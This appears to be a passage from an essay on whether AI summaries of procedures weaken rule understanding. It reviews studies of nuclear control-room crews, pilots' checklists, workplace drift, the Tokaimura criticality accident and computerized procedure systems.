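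Another step required the crew to start safety injection, which pumps emergency cooling water into the reactor, if pressure there was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. Seven crews reached this step, all with pressure below the limit. Rapid cooling can lower the pressure without any leak, because cooler water takes up less space, and starting the injection unnecessarily could have made them lose the feedwater they had just recovered. All seven skipped the step, which was correct for five of them. The other two wrongly attributed the falling pressure to cooling when the relief valve was still leaking.

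The two crews that were wrong had failed to notice the leak earlier. Five others had noticed it and shut it off, and three never had a leak because they had closed a backup valve at the start. The misunderstanding that left two crews with a leak also led them to skip the step that would have dealt with it. This is the study's best argument for following steps literally. A step that works without a diagnosis protects people whose diagnosis is wrong, as long as they do not skip the step because of that diagnosis.

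One of the two crews still started the injection when the reactor water came too close to boiling. This is one of the further grounds for injection listed on a page that applies throughout the procedure. The other crew's reactor had reached the same condition, but the crew had not realised it when the simulation ended. That crew was unusual because everyone except the supervisor knew the scenario beforehand and gave him readings without interpreting them.

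Following the procedure literally could also be a mistake. Five crews had no leak, but the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, fell so low that it met a different condition on that page for starting the injection. One crew started an unnecessary injection at once. Three looked at the other readings, concluded that their own cooling had caused the low level, and decided against the injection. The fifth never considered the condition.

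Understanding also helped crews to comply. Three crews missed an instruction to switch procedures and continued in the wrong one. All three noticed within two steps, because they reached a check on an automatic action they knew had not happened, and they went back to find their mistake. In another crew, the supervisor caught an error in the procedure. He had found no sign of high radiation, but saw that the correct answer would take him to the procedure for a burst steam generator tube, which made no sense. He got his superior's approval to ignore it. The plant has since corrected the wording.

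### A caution that most crews did not use

In the third scenario, the crews had permission to use their judgement, but most did not recognize it. Early in the loss-of-feedwater procedure, they had to block the automatic start of safety injection (SI). A caution beside that step warned that "manual SI actuation may be required if conditions degrade". Conditions did degrade as water kept escaping through the leaking valve and, in most cases, a steam bubble formed in the top of the reactor vessel.

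The decision was difficult because starting the injection would have restored the reactor's water but could have delayed the recovery of the feedwater, or forced the crew to use a less desirable way of cooling the core. Few of the eight crews weighed the benefit against the drawbacks. Six discussed starting the injection or moving to the other way of cooling. Four of the six decided against it because they could find no procedural guidance directing them to do it, and two postponed the decision. A seventh crew said afterwards that it would have considered the injection if conditions had continued to get worse.

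Four of the eight crews had read the caution aloud when they blocked the automatic start, but none mentioned it when they were deciding what to do. When the instructor pointed it out in the debriefing, the crews did not think it applied. Six of the eight believed they could do nothing until some explicit limit in the procedures was met, and they understood "degrade" to mean reaching such a limit. Roth and colleagues stopped the simulation before any crew reached the most likely limit, a reactor vessel water level of 40%, so nobody knows whether they would have waited.

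At plant 2, nine of ten crews read the same caution aloud, and two of them brought it up later when they were worried about the reactor. Some crews thought a moderately low pressurizer level counted as degraded. The difference between the plants might come from reading the caution aloud, but they also had different procedures, simulators and training.

This result complicates the argument that AI summaries weaken understanding of rules. All these people had the complete text, and half the crews at plant 1 had just said the sentence aloud, but it still did not tell them what they were free to do. An AI summary that dropped the caution would have removed words that were having no effect. A clearer sentence might have helped more than a longer document, and Roth and colleagues suggested clarifying what the phrase meant. The crews had also learned to look for explicit limits, which probably shaped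 how they read anything less definite.

### How often crews failed, and what procedures are for

In every scenario, at least one crew failed to take the right action because it could not identify the source of the problem. Roth and colleagues put the share of such crews at roughly 10%, which counts only the clearest failures. In the scenario with the caution, three of the eight crews never identified the leaking valve. The researchers built the emergencies to be difficult, so 10% is not an estimate of how often crews fail in real ones. These failures would not necessarily have damaged the reactor, because the procedures would eventually have led even the confused crews to actions that protected the core.

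Some failures had little to do with reading or reasoning. In one crew, a supervisor saw that the tank had burst but never told the others, who did not find the leak until late in the event. In the leak scenarios, six crews split up, with some members following the steps while others looked for the fault, and they began cooling the plant after 33 minutes on average. Ten crews that alternated between the two jobs took 52 minutes. Judging whether a procedure fits takes time and attention, and a five-member crew can spare more of both than a supervisor working alone.

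The report sets out three views of what emergency procedures are for, and each gives its results a different meaning.

On the first view, procedures should give detailed guidance for every contingency, so the gaps that the crews had to fill are defects to be fixed by rewriting the text. Some of the gaps were of this kind. The industry's generic guidelines had already been updated to link the ordinary leak procedure directly to the one that plant 1's crews could not reach. But plant 2 had such a link, and its crews missed it because of the order in which the alarms came. It would be hard to write procedures that allow for every possible timing.

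The second view is that procedures only have to prevent serious damage to the core and need not be the best response to each fault. On this view, crews that followed them by rote would eventually have reached the remedy, so the diagnosis and planning that the researchers recorded were unnecessary, and possibly undesirable. The two crews that skipped the injection step give this view some support. But the accident would have become worse before crews following the procedures by rote reached the remedy. In the leak scenarios the reactor would have lost a large amount of its cooling water, and with the feedwater gone, the water in the reactor vessel would have fallen below 40%.

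The third view is that plants are too complex for procedure writers to foresee everything, and that operators need to be able to judge the situation and adapt. Roth and colleagues prefer this view but acknowledge that their results do not settle the matter. They also rely on real incidents with several faults at once and on attempts to write complete procedures in other fields.

The first two views are close to Model 1 and the third to Model 2. Which view is right also determines how much harm a loss of rule understanding would do. If the second is right, crews with less understanding would respond more slowly and let the plant get into a worse state, but the written steps would usually prevent a disaster. That harm is real, but smaller than one might expect from the argument about AI summaries.

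On the third view, training should cover three kinds of knowledge: how the plant's systems affect each other, which goals matter most and how to reach them, and the logic of the procedures, including the purpose of individual steps. The researchers recommended practising on emergencies that force crews to tell a fault from the effects of their own actions. They also wanted displays that help crews make this distinction and predict an action's side effects. Because crews had looked ahead, gone back and consulted several procedures at once, a computerized version would have to be easy to navigate.

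### Strict and flexible crews

Massaiu directly compared crews that followed the procedures closely with crews that followed them loosely, which the 1994 study did not do. The comparison used three studies on a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden in Norway, with 14 crews from a Swedish plant, five from three American plants, and six from the same Swedish plant.

The first study tested specialists who predict human error. Many assumed that crews would follow the procedures strictly. This was roughly true in standard emergencies with a single fault, but not when the researchers added more faults. One of the harder scenarios was based on a real event at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona on 14 March 1993, when a tube burst in a steam generator. The usual clue is a radiation alarm, but the monitors were not in alarm either time the crew reached the step that checks for it. Their training encouraged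 strict compliance and discouraged them from repeating the check. They eventually concluded for themselves that a tube had burst and entered a more general recovery procedure that would deal with the leak and give them another chance to diagnose it.

In the simulated version, nine of the 14 Swedish crews went to the procedure for a burst tube although its stated condition had not been met. Across the two hard scenarios, most crews that acted on their own judgement succeeded, while crews that followed the text literally typically ran out of time. As at Palo Verde, the crews that used their own judgement still worked from the written procedures but decided for themselves which one applied.

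Many people attribute the Swedish results to a relaxed national attitude to procedures. American crews have a reputation for strictness, but they varied widely in the second study. For a leak outside the containment, Massaiu listed 13 things that a crew might do or discuss without a step requiring it, such as sending someone to look for water. Three crews did 11 or 12 of them, and the other two did three and one. The crew that did three came from the same plant as two of the most active crews, so plant policy cannot fully explain the difference.

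Following the procedure strictly sometimes defeated the purpose of a step. The burst-tube procedure had crews send staff to measure radiation in samples from the steam generators. The staff then phoned to ask the crew to open the sampling valves, since without flow there was nothing to measure. One crew waited until the procedure explicitly allowed this, then forgot to open the valves and lost a chance to correct its diagnosis.

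The stricter crews did worse overall. They were slower to deal with the planned difficulties, released radioactive material they could have contained, and left smaller safety margins. They were also not consistently faster at the main tasks. Most decisions crews made on their own improved safety, though some harmed it.

These results support Model 2 less than they seem to. Strict crews were bound to struggle because the researchers designed the American scenarios so that literal compliance would cause problems at critical moments. They might do much better in a representative sample of emergencies. Reviews of significant events at nuclear plants have found that most involved unusual conditions, but events become significant partly because something unusual has happened.

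It is also unclear how far following procedures strictly caused crews to perform badly. Massaiu reports that less proficient crews tend to follow procedures mechanically when the situation overwhelms them, so some crews may have been strict because they no longer understood what was happening. If this is common, telling crews to be more flexible would do little good, because they would not understand the situation well enough to adapt the procedure.

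Massaiu (2018), in *Naturalistic decision making in process control*, describes crews as switching between two ways of working. In "narrowing", they attend only to what the current step refers to. In the "holistic view", they look for other information, explain how the plant reached its present state and ask whether the procedure still suits it. Both are useful, since a crew that questioned everything would never finish a procedure. The danger is "persistent narrowing", in which a crew needs the holistic view but cannot reach it. Typically, the crew starts to discuss the problem, makes no progress and goes back to reading out steps. The longer this continues, the further the crew falls behind what is happening in the plant.

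The procedure's text also matters. The model distinguishes detailed guidance, which gives exact directions, from loose guidance, which leaves crews to evaluate a trend or choose the next procedure. Massaiu and a colleague applied it to 74 critical decisions by four crews handling a burst tube. Almost every time a crew moved to a wrong procedure, the guidance was loose and the crew was in persistent narrowing. Massaiu had chosen these crews because they had the most difficulty, and he warns that the data set is small. Even so, the pattern agrees with the 1994 results. Crews can manage without much understanding when the instructions are exact, but they go wrong where the text leaves a choice.

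The same paper describes a French model in which a team puts some of its effort into carrying out the current rules, but also has to check constantly that the rules are still suitable and replace them when they are not. Stable periods may last for hours, and the changes between them only minutes. A crew that waited until its procedure stopped fitting to learn what the procedure assumed would therefore have little time to do so.

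### Pilots and their handbook

Airline pilots use a Quick Reference Handbook, a collection of checklists for emergencies and other abnormal situations. They are meant to find the right checklist and work through it. For *Using a procedure doesn't mean following it*, Carim, Saurin and colleagues (2016) observed and interviewed pilots and analysed technical documents. They found that some situations were far more complicated than the procedure was written for. Pilots coped by combining several sources of help, and often consulted fragments of the checklists instead of following them from start to finish. Dekker co-wrote the paper, which takes the approach of his Model 2.

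The paper recommends dividing emergency checklists into smaller units that pilots can follow independently, and sometimes offering choices in place of mandatory instructions. AI assistants are good at supplying fragments, but these pilots picked the fragments themselves from a handbook written for their work, so they had to decide which part applied to their problem. When an assistant supplies the fragment, the software does much of the selecting. None of the studies of pilots or reactor crews can show whether this changes what people understand, because none gave some crews the full procedure and others a shorter version. Carim and colleagues also observed what pilots do, which does not establish that consulting fragments is safer than reading the whole checklist.

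In a more recent study, *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) put pilots in situations that no checklist fully covered. Twelve crews flew a Boeing 747 and ten flew an Airbus A330 in a research simulator at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). The 747 crews had to abandon a landing, then lost the autopilot's control of their heading, and then hit birds that disabled one engine and damaged two others.

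The Airbus scenario contained a sharper conflict between rule and situation. Rising oil temperature in the second engine could trigger a warning that called for the crew to shut it down. Soon afterwards, lightning damaged the first engine's thrust control and made the automatic thrust system unreliable, a failure the researchers had invented and no manual described. Crews that had obeyed the warning now relied on an engine they could not control properly, but restarting the second engine, or keeping it running, would break the procedure. This is close to the double bind that Dekker described. A storm was also approaching the nearest airport, so crews had to choose between landing soon and flying further with engine trouble.

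Woltjer and colleagues analysed the crews' talk and actions at four levels, from small adjustments of speed up to the choice of destination. Crews that performed well moved between the levels often and regularly. They let what they noticed while flying change their plans, and used their plans to decide what to watch. The analysis agreed with the ratings that industry experts gave the same crews. The holistic view described at Halden is much the same habit, found in a different industry with a different method. Neither study can separate the effect of this habit from the crews' skill, since a crew that is coping well also has more attention for the larger picture.

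Mohrmann and Field (2017), in *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck*, tried to change how crews handled an Airbus emergency. They taught some crews to gain time first, then investigate, act and plan in repeated cycles, and gave them a reference card. Seven crews had only this preparation, four also had a display of risks that explained causes and possible actions, and three had neither. The training alone did not produce the intended behaviour, and on some measures the crews did the opposite. Crews with the display did more to prepare for what might go wrong next. The groups were very small, and links between the intended behaviour and safer flying were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

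## Adaptation and drift in everyday work

Emergencies are rare, so people usually decide whether a rule fits during ordinary work, when nobody is filming them and ignoring the rule will probably do no harm. Because they will face the same decision again tomorrow, what they do today can change what they regard as normal.

An adaptation is a deliberate change to a procedure, or departure from it, to suit the situation. A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule, whatever the motive. Drift happens when ordinary practice slowly moves away from the written procedure until the departure becomes normal.

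Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, describes a rule that helps to tell these apart. A British company that builds and maintains roads required its electricians to work in pairs. One went up in the basket of a lift while the other stood at the bottom and looked out for the public and for the colleague above. Suppose the person at the bottom goes to the toilet. The electrician in the basket might do any of the following:

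- Come down and work on the ground until the partner returns. This is an adaptation that keeps to the rule.
- See that only one screw remains and nobody is walking below, and finish the job. This is an adaptation and also a violation.
- Carry on because waiting is boring. This is a violation but not an adaptation, because nothing about the situation called for it.
- Fail to notice that the partner has gone. This is an error, since a violation has to be deliberate.

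This becomes drift if the partner starts to spend the whole job in the van with a newspaper, calling out "Are you ok?" now and then, and other pairs do the same. The paperwork still records two people on the job, and a new electrician learns that this is what working in pairs means. A construction manager told Iszatt-White about the toilet break, and a safety adviser suspected that sitting in the van with a newspaper was common. Iszatt-White found that experienced electricians routinely got round the rule in such ways because they thought it unnecessary.

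### How a departure becomes normal

Dekker lists four ingredients of drift, drawing on several earlier researchers. In the order in which they would affect the electricians, they are:

1. Someone writes the rule for the worst case, such as an electrician who needs help at once. On most days nobody needs help, and workers have time to recover from small mistakes. The rule therefore seems excessive, and people are tempted to change the practice.
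2. Managers press for output. They can easily measure punctuality or the number of jobs finished, but it is much harder to measure how much safety a crew gives up to achieve them.
3. Nothing goes wrong, and people take this as proof that the departure is safe. It becomes the new starting point, so the next departure again looks like a small step.
4. The departure becomes the practice. An outsider sees a violation, but the workers see themselves as complying with the way their group does the job, and may regard the quicker way as a sign of skill.

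Scott Snook developed his account of this process, which he called "practical drift", in a study of the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown over northern Iraq. He described a movement from tightly coupled rules, which assume that each group depends closely on what the others do, to loosely coupled practice. In everyday work the groups may hardly depend on each other, so each can change its habits without trouble. This becomes dangerous when they suddenly do depend on each other and some no longer follow the shared rules. After the shootdown, headquarters issued many new rules that again covered the worst case, so on Snook's account crews would face the same pressure to drift.

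The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to describe how the organisation came to accept routine violations as part of its work. Small departures added up to a disproportionate result, and because each step was small, people inside the organisation did not recognise it as a departure.

Past success is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose a shortcut raises the chance of an accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per job. A crew that takes the shortcut 200 times has an 82% chance of seeing no accident, compared with 99.8% for a crew that follows the rule. Most crews that take the shortcut will therefore not learn from experience that it is riskier. A crew would need about 3,000 jobs without an accident to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 per job.

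### Mechanics, road crews and a flight squadron

Mechanics in line maintenance, the checks and repairs done on aircraft between flights, have many reasons to depart from procedures. Dekker, summarizing studies by Van Avermaete and Hakkeling-Mesland (2001) and by McDonald and colleagues (2002), writes that mechanics may have half an hour to deal with an aircraft that has many faults, far from base and without the right tools or parts. They manage by improvising, teach each other how to do it, and write their own unofficial documents.

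When a mechanic signs off a job, the supervisor takes the signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedures, but the mechanic means that the job got done despite the shortages. Safe flights give the supervisor no reason to suspect otherwise. After an accident, investigators find violations and managers demand compliance, but the informal system stays hidden and the shortages remain. McDonald and colleagues called this a "cycle of stability". Dekker gives no figures for how often mechanics departed from procedures or how often harm followed, so his summary is better evidence that supervisors can miss drift than that drift in maintenance is dangerous.

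Iszatt-White observed more of the work directly. She interviewed managers and supervisors at the road company, sat in on safety training and meetings, and watched crews at work, sometimes travelling in their vehicles. On motorways and large sites a supervisor or safety officer had to accompany her, and she warns that workers may have behaved differently in front of someone who could report back to managers.

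Some of the clearest drift was in the use of vibrating tools, which can slowly cause vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition. Workers used pneumatic drills without the protective gloves the company supplied, worked past the legal daily limit and estimated their exposure at the end of the day. Managers overlooked this because enforcing the limit would have meant rescheduling jobs. When Iszatt-White asked about the risk, workers regularly told her that they had done the job for 20 years without problems, although everyone seemed to know somebody with the condition.

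Sometimes the rule did not suit the work. The company required hard hats on all its sites, although little can fall on people laying tarmac on a motorway. Workers putting out signs had to run across three lanes of traffic with a sign while trying to keep the hat on. The company later granted local exemptions, including one for this situation. Unlike drift, an exemption is a departure from the rule that someone with authority has examined and recorded.

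On the contracts with the lowest accident rates, workers raised such problems at regular safety meetings. At one meeting, a worker explained that anti-vibration gloves got stuck in the grip of a tool, and the contract manager decided to test other combinations of tools and gloves straight away. These contracts may have had fewer accidents for other reasons too, but the meetings let managers hear about departures from procedure before they became habits.

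Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, studied how Model 1 and Model 2 affected a squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force with 55 staff and about 30 aircraft. They asked 12 people what made their jobs difficult and how they dealt with it, and turned the answers into 33 scenarios. In all but two, following the rules hindered safety, productivity or building expertise.

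In 22 scenarios the staff had worked out a routine of their own, which nobody had designed into the rules.

| What the researchers found about the 22 routines | Number |
|---|---|
| Helped the squadron to reach its goals | 20 |
| Broke a rule, regulation or guideline | 12 |
| Broke a rule and were invisible outside the squadron | 7 |
| Made work safer | 4 |
| Made work slightly riskier | 4 |
| Had been tested for new risks | 1 |
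| Had become part of the official rules | 0 |

The researchers judged that the official approach mostly matched Model 1 and the routines mostly matched Model 2. They recommend combining the two by letting staff knowingly depart from a rule but requiring them to discuss the result and the risks afterwards.

This comparison does not show that Model 2 works better. The researchers defined a routine as something outside the official design, which is already close to Model 2, and they chose the squadron because it seemed good at inventing routines. The safety ratings also depend on what people said about routines that hardly anyone had tested. The study is stronger evidence on visibility, because it shows that a small unit can run on working rules that the people responsible for the official rules have never seen.

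Two of the routines that broke no rules were documents that staff had made. Staff found the rules of engagement, which set out when and how they may use force, hard to interpret, and had become overcautious for fear of breaking them. One employee wrote a briefing that gave more background, and the researchers judged that it improved safety and expertise. Staff also had to carry a large set of rules on tablets, and finding the right one during training took too long, so someone combined them into a single file with shortcuts to each. The briefing added explanation and the file made the full text quicker to reach, so staff who used them were not relying on less than the original rules.

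### The accident at Tokaimura

On 30 September 1999, workers at a uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction in a tank. JCO, which owned the plant, had been shortening its process for years.

The hazard was criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. For uranium in solution, this depends on the amount of uranium, its concentration, its enrichment (the proportion of uranium-235) and the shape of the container. In a tall, narrow vessel, enough neutrons escape through the sides to stop the reaction. JCO's workers usually handled uranium enriched to 3–5%, but the company occasionally made a solution of 18.8% enriched uranium for an experimental reactor. The company's licence set a limit of 2.4 kg for this material.

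The International Atomic Energy Agency sent three experts to Japan two weeks after the accident, and its *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999) describes the approved process. Workers were to dissolve uranium powder in a dissolution tank, mix the solution in a narrow column and transfer it to a precipitation tank. The precipitation tank was 45 cm wide and had a water jacket for cooling, so its shape gave no protection.

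JCO changed the process in stages. By about 1993 workers were dissolving the powder in steel buckets, which was faster, and in 1995 they began mixing several batches together in the narrow column. JCO added the buckets to its manual in 1996 without asking the regulator. A US delegation also investigated and reported its findings in *U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Toki-Mura, Japan* (Richardson, 2000). The delegation dated the first use of buckets to 1986, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the plant began work on this material in 1993. It agreed with the other investigators about the order of the changes.

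| | Approved process | JCO's own procedure | What workers did in September 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolving the powder | Dissolution tank | Steel bucket | Steel bucket |
| Mixing the solution | Narrow column | Narrow column | Wide precipitation tank |
| Uranium in one vessel | Up to 2.4 kg | About 15 kg | About 16.6 kg |
| Protection against criticality | Mass limit and narrow shape | Narrow shape | None |

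On 29 September three workers poured four batches into the precipitation tank through a funnel. They continued the next morning, and at about 10:35, as they added the seventh batch, the solution became critical. Water in the cooling jacket reflected neutrons back into the tank and helped keep the reaction going for about 20 hours, until staff drained the water. Two of the workers died, on 21 December 1999 and 27 April 2000, according to the WISE Uranium Project. The authorities evacuated 161 people and advised about 310,000 to stay indoors.

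JCO told the US delegation that it trained workers on the mass limits but not on the consequences of criticality. The delegation concluded that the workers would not have known why the limits mattered to their safety. Two of the three workers had never run this process, and the third had only a few months' experience with it.

Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident*, report the workers' own reasons for using the precipitation tank. The column was inconvenient for mixing, the working conditions were bad, and they wanted to finish early so that they could train new colleagues from the first stage of the process. They also knew that workers had put about 16 kg of uranium into the column in 1995 and 1996 without trouble, so they expected the same amount to be safe in the tank. But safety depended on the shape of the vessel as well as the amount,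 and they apparently did not know that the column had been safe because it was narrow.

Before starting, the workers asked an expert in the company's management whether they could safely mix the solution in the tank. The expert said yes, apparently thinking they meant low-enriched uranium. The answer depended on the enrichment level, which neither side stated. If the workers did not know that enrichment mattered, they had no reason to mention it.

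This makes Tokaimura look like a warning about following steps without knowing the reasons for them, and the NRC (2000) largely took that view. It judged that the accident would very probably not have happened if the workers had known that certain actions could cause criticality. But there is also strong evidence that the workers simply broke the rules. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), the official Japanese account, names violation of procedures as the direct cause and lack of risk awareness as the underlying cause. The workers had learned about mass limits but put almost seven times the permitted amount into the tank. Obeying the limit would have prevented the accident, whether or not they understood the reason for it.

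The company also knew it was breaking the rules. Its spokesmen told the media that it had not submitted its second procedure to the regulator because it knew the regulator would refuse. Nuke Info Tokyo's *JCO Criticality Accident*, an article by a Japanese campaign group that read the court records, reports that mixing in the column required an illegal improvised pipe that staff had to hide from visiting inspectors. According to the surviving worker, avoiding this was one reason for the last step, using the tank.

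Lack of understanding therefore explains the workers' behaviour better than the company's. More explanation would probably have alarmed the workers, who were standing next to the tank. The managers knew they were departing from the licence, although they too seem to have believed that criticality was impossible there. They were also under commercial pressure. Tsuchiya and colleagues report that JCO's sales fell from 3.25 billion yen in 1991 to 1.72 billion in 1998, and that it cut its technical staff from 34 to 20. The company encouraged workers to improve production, and often revised its manuals after workers had changed what they did.

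The accident is weaker evidence about shortened documents. JCO removed equipment and limits from a process, and the workers lacked an explanation because nobody had taught it to them, not because someone had cut it from a text they used to read. The case also shows that equipment design can protect workers who don't understand the hazard. A tank too narrow for criticality would have protected them, and the Nuclear Safety Commission recommended limits on volume as well as mass for such equipment.

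### Can understanding make drift worse?

A critic could accept premise 2, that people must understand a rule to judge whether it fits a situation, and still doubt that more understanding leads to better decisions. Someone who knows what a rule is for can usually think of a reason why it does not matter today. A novice who knows only the steps cannot make that argument and may simply follow them. If this is right, AI summaries that left people knowing only the steps might reduce drift.

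The field studies support this objection. The electricians who ignored the two-person rule were the experienced ones, and mechanics took pride in their improvised methods. Iszatt-White attributes much rule-breaking to a wish to get the job done combined with "self-efficacy", people's belief that they are skilled enough not to need the rule.

In her most striking case, a foreman developed white finger after using a chainsaw for too many hours to bring a tree-clearing contract back on schedule. He knew the danger, and he told her he had also known how many hours he should be exposed to vibration, but he exceeded them. Nobody had ordered him to, though managers praised him for catching up and did not ask how one saw operator could be clearing so much.

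However, many of the workers had more confidence than understanding. Iszatt-White found that they remembered the rules but not the explanations for them. A worker who cites 20 trouble-free years has missed that white finger develops slowly, so early good health proves little. The workers at Tokaimura also relied on past success because they did not know what had made it possible. Drift can evidently happen without understanding, and the foreman's case shows that it can also happen with understanding. None of these studies measured understanding separately from experience, so they cannot show which of the two matters more.

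The objection is that learning the reasons for a rule improves a person's ability to judge, d′, but also lowers their threshold for departing from the rule, c. In the earlier signal detection illustration, a person with a d′ of 2 and the best threshold made about 10 errors in 1,000 cases. Someone with a d′ of 4 whose confidence has lowered the threshold to 1 makes about 157, nearly all of them unnecessary departures. In this example, the harm from the lower threshold outweighs the benefit of better judgment.

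The risk also depends on the kind of hazard. Iszatt-White distinguishes "uncontrollable" risks, such as a car crashing through the cones around a motorway site, from "invisible" ones, such as vibration and noise, whose effects appear much later. Rules give limited protection against a car, so workers have to stay alert. She watched a man directing traffic pull his colleague, who was cutting into the road in ear defenders, out of the way of a lorry. With vibration, workers do better to trust the exposure limit than their own sense of how they are doing. Protecting against one kind of risk can increase the other, since the ear defenders that protected the colleague's hearing also stopped him from hearing traffic.

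Premise 2 still holds, but it needs a narrower definition of useful understanding. Knowing a rule's purpose is not enough if people overestimate how often they can safely ignore it. They also need to know how rarely the rule fails and whether they would notice in time if they were wrong. Supervisors need this as much as workers do, because the signatures and time sheets they see can look the same whether or not anyone followed the rule.

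### When the short version becomes the rule

The company manual at JCO and the mechanics' unofficial notes both described the job differently from the official version. An AI summary that everyone consults could do the same. This is an inference from human-written documents, since none of these studies involved AI.

Suppose an AI assistant summarizes the two-person rule as requiring two electricians to attend, and omits that one must stand at the bottom and watch. A pair who leave one person in the van would then be following the only version they have read, and would not know they had departed from the rule. A mechanic who writes a shortcut in a notebook has at least some idea of what the official procedure requires, but someone who has read only the summary may not. The same answer could also reach crews at many sites, so that a new recruit would find no crew still doing the job the old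 way.

In other respects AI summaries might be less prone to drift than informal practice. An assistant that works from the official text each time does not add new small departures to earlier ones, as a crew can. Managers can also read its answers, whereas the squadron's hidden routines became known only through interviews. But if the assistant also searches records of past jobs, as Atomic Canyon's Neutron does, it may present what crews have been doing as what they should do.

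## Checklists, handbooks and computerized procedures

People in hazardous industries worked from short documents long before AI assistants. Pilots run checklists, surgical teams keep crisis cards, and since about 1990 some control-room crews have had software that guides them through emergency procedures. If these aids make work safer without weakening anyone's judgement, the worry about AI summaries may be exaggerated.

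A checklist leaves out some of a longer document's content, while a computerized procedure usually keeps the content but does some of the work of using it. Premise 4 of the argument covers both content and effort, and an AI assistant can remove both at once.

### How people make condensed procedures

A condensed procedure is an official short version of a longer one, written by people. For an airliner's Quick Reference Handbook, the manufacturer decides which failures need a checklist and which steps go into it. Airlines may adapt the text to their own fleets, under their regulator's supervision. Revision numbers or dates let crews confirm that they have the current version. Pilots study the aircraft's systems and its longer manuals, practise with the handbook in a simulator, and take regular tests.

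This process does not always produce a good document. *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000) reports that a 1989 NRC analysis of emergency procedures found faults were likely wherever a plant lacked a team from several disciplines, an independent review, a system for keeping the text from degrading, or managers' commitment. Swissair's official smoke checklist left landing until the end. But every crew had the same words, so investigators could find the fault and the industry could correct it for everyone.

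There is good evidence that such documents help. In a 2013 trial by Arriaga and colleagues, 17 operating-room teams missed 6% of the key steps in simulated crises such as cardiac arrest when they had checklists, and 23% when they did not. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, a NASA bibliography (Feldman, Barshi and colleagues, 2017), includes a smaller test in which 16 Boeing 737 pilots talked through five abnormal situations at a table. Some checklists begin with "memory items", steps that pilots must know by heart. In this test, working from memory led pilots to misidentify the failure, choose the wrong checklist and make mistakes in the steps.

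Both studies compared a short document with memory, not with a longer document. The checklists reminded trained professionals of things they had already learned, whereas a planner who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar procedure has not learned it.

### When people stop reading the checklist

Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener studied airline crews' use of checklists in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly by observing them in flight. They found pilots taking shortcuts, such as calling out several items at once, and described how a pilot who expects a switch to be in its usual position may "see" it there when it is not and give the usual reply. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew did not run the taxi checklist, which would have prompted them to check the flaps, and took off from Detroit without extending them. The crash killed 156 people.

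Barshi and Healy (1993) reproduced part of the problem on paper. In their three experiments, as summarized by Feldman and colleagues, people checked sets of multiplication problems for mistakes. They found fewer mistakes when every set had the problems in the same order than when the order varied. They found more when an alert interrupted the routine.

This weakens the earlier suggestion, made in support of premise 3, that workers who read the same limitation on every job have repeated chances to wonder why it is there. After enough repetitions they may hardly take it in, and an assistant that words its answers differently each time might hold their attention better. However, fixed wording makes omissions easier to notice. A pilot who has run the same checklist hundreds of times may notice if the other pilot skips an item, whereas someone reading a text for the first time has no familiar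 version to compare it with.

### Putting the procedure on a screen

The closest precedent for an AI assistant is probably the computerized procedure. At the Beznau plant in Switzerland, a system built by Westinghouse showed the shift supervisor the current step, compared it with live plant data and marked it as satisfied or not. It displayed the alternative action only if the step failed or the supervisor asked to see it. It also monitored conditions that apply throughout a procedure, which crews using paper have to remember. One crew in the 1994 simulator study had not noticed that its reactor met such a condition.

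The Beznau system could not operate the plant. It moved to the next step only when the supervisor clicked, and the supervisor could go to any step in any procedure at any time. Its designers kept the wording of the paper version, partly because changing it might have raised regulatory questions, so the system was more a way of reading the full text with much of the checking already done than a summary.

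The NRC's review describes four simulator tests of such systems against paper.

| Test | Participants | Results with the computerized version |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1990 | 6 crews, then 12 | Faster on 16 of 18 timed responses, with about half as many errors |
| Norway, 1990 | 14 operators | Slower to find the right procedure, with no significant difference in errors |
| Japan, 1993 | 10 crews | About half as many errors |
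| United States, 1995 | 16 operators in pairs | A quarter of the errors in a loss-of-coolant accident, but no difference for a burst steam generator tube |

These results look fairly good for the software, but the Taiwanese and American researchers counted errors in a way that favoured it. They treated any departure from a prescribed path through the procedure as an error. In the American test, looking ahead at later steps counted as an error. In Taiwan, the researchers took the path from the software itself and told the crews using the software to follow it word for word, but gave the paper crews no similar instruction. A crew that correctly skipped an unsuitable step would therefore have scored worse than one that carried it out.

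Lack of practice with the paper version may also explain part of the gap. One Taiwanese crew that studied its paper flowcharts beforehand responded about as fast as the crews using the software. Neither the Taiwanese nor the American test measured how well crews understood the state of the plant.

### Five crews at Beznau

Emilie Roth, who co-wrote the 1994 study, and John O'Hara looked at this understanding more directly in a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002). It describes five Beznau crews of four to six people during their first week of simulator training with the system, in 1997. The plant had installed a new alarm system at the same time, so the procedures were not the only change.

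With paper procedures, the supervisor reads out a step, a board operator finds the reading and calls it back, and everyone hears both. The software gave the supervisor the reading directly. Supervisors said they worked faster and with less mental effort. The board operators no longer had to fetch numbers, so they could watch the plant and talk to each other more. Most thought they understood the plant better as a result.

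The crews also became quieter, and a couple of board operators felt they were losing the overall picture. One said he had followed events better when he heard every step aloud. A colleague in the same crew disagreed, and thought their views differed because he knew the structure of the procedures better. This suggests that people who already understand the procedures lose less when the software takes over part of the work.

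In one exercise, a steam pipe broke. The board operators spotted the break and closed valves to isolate it, but did not tell the supervisor. By the time he reached the step that checks for this fault, the readings were normal again, so he did not learn of the break during the exercise.

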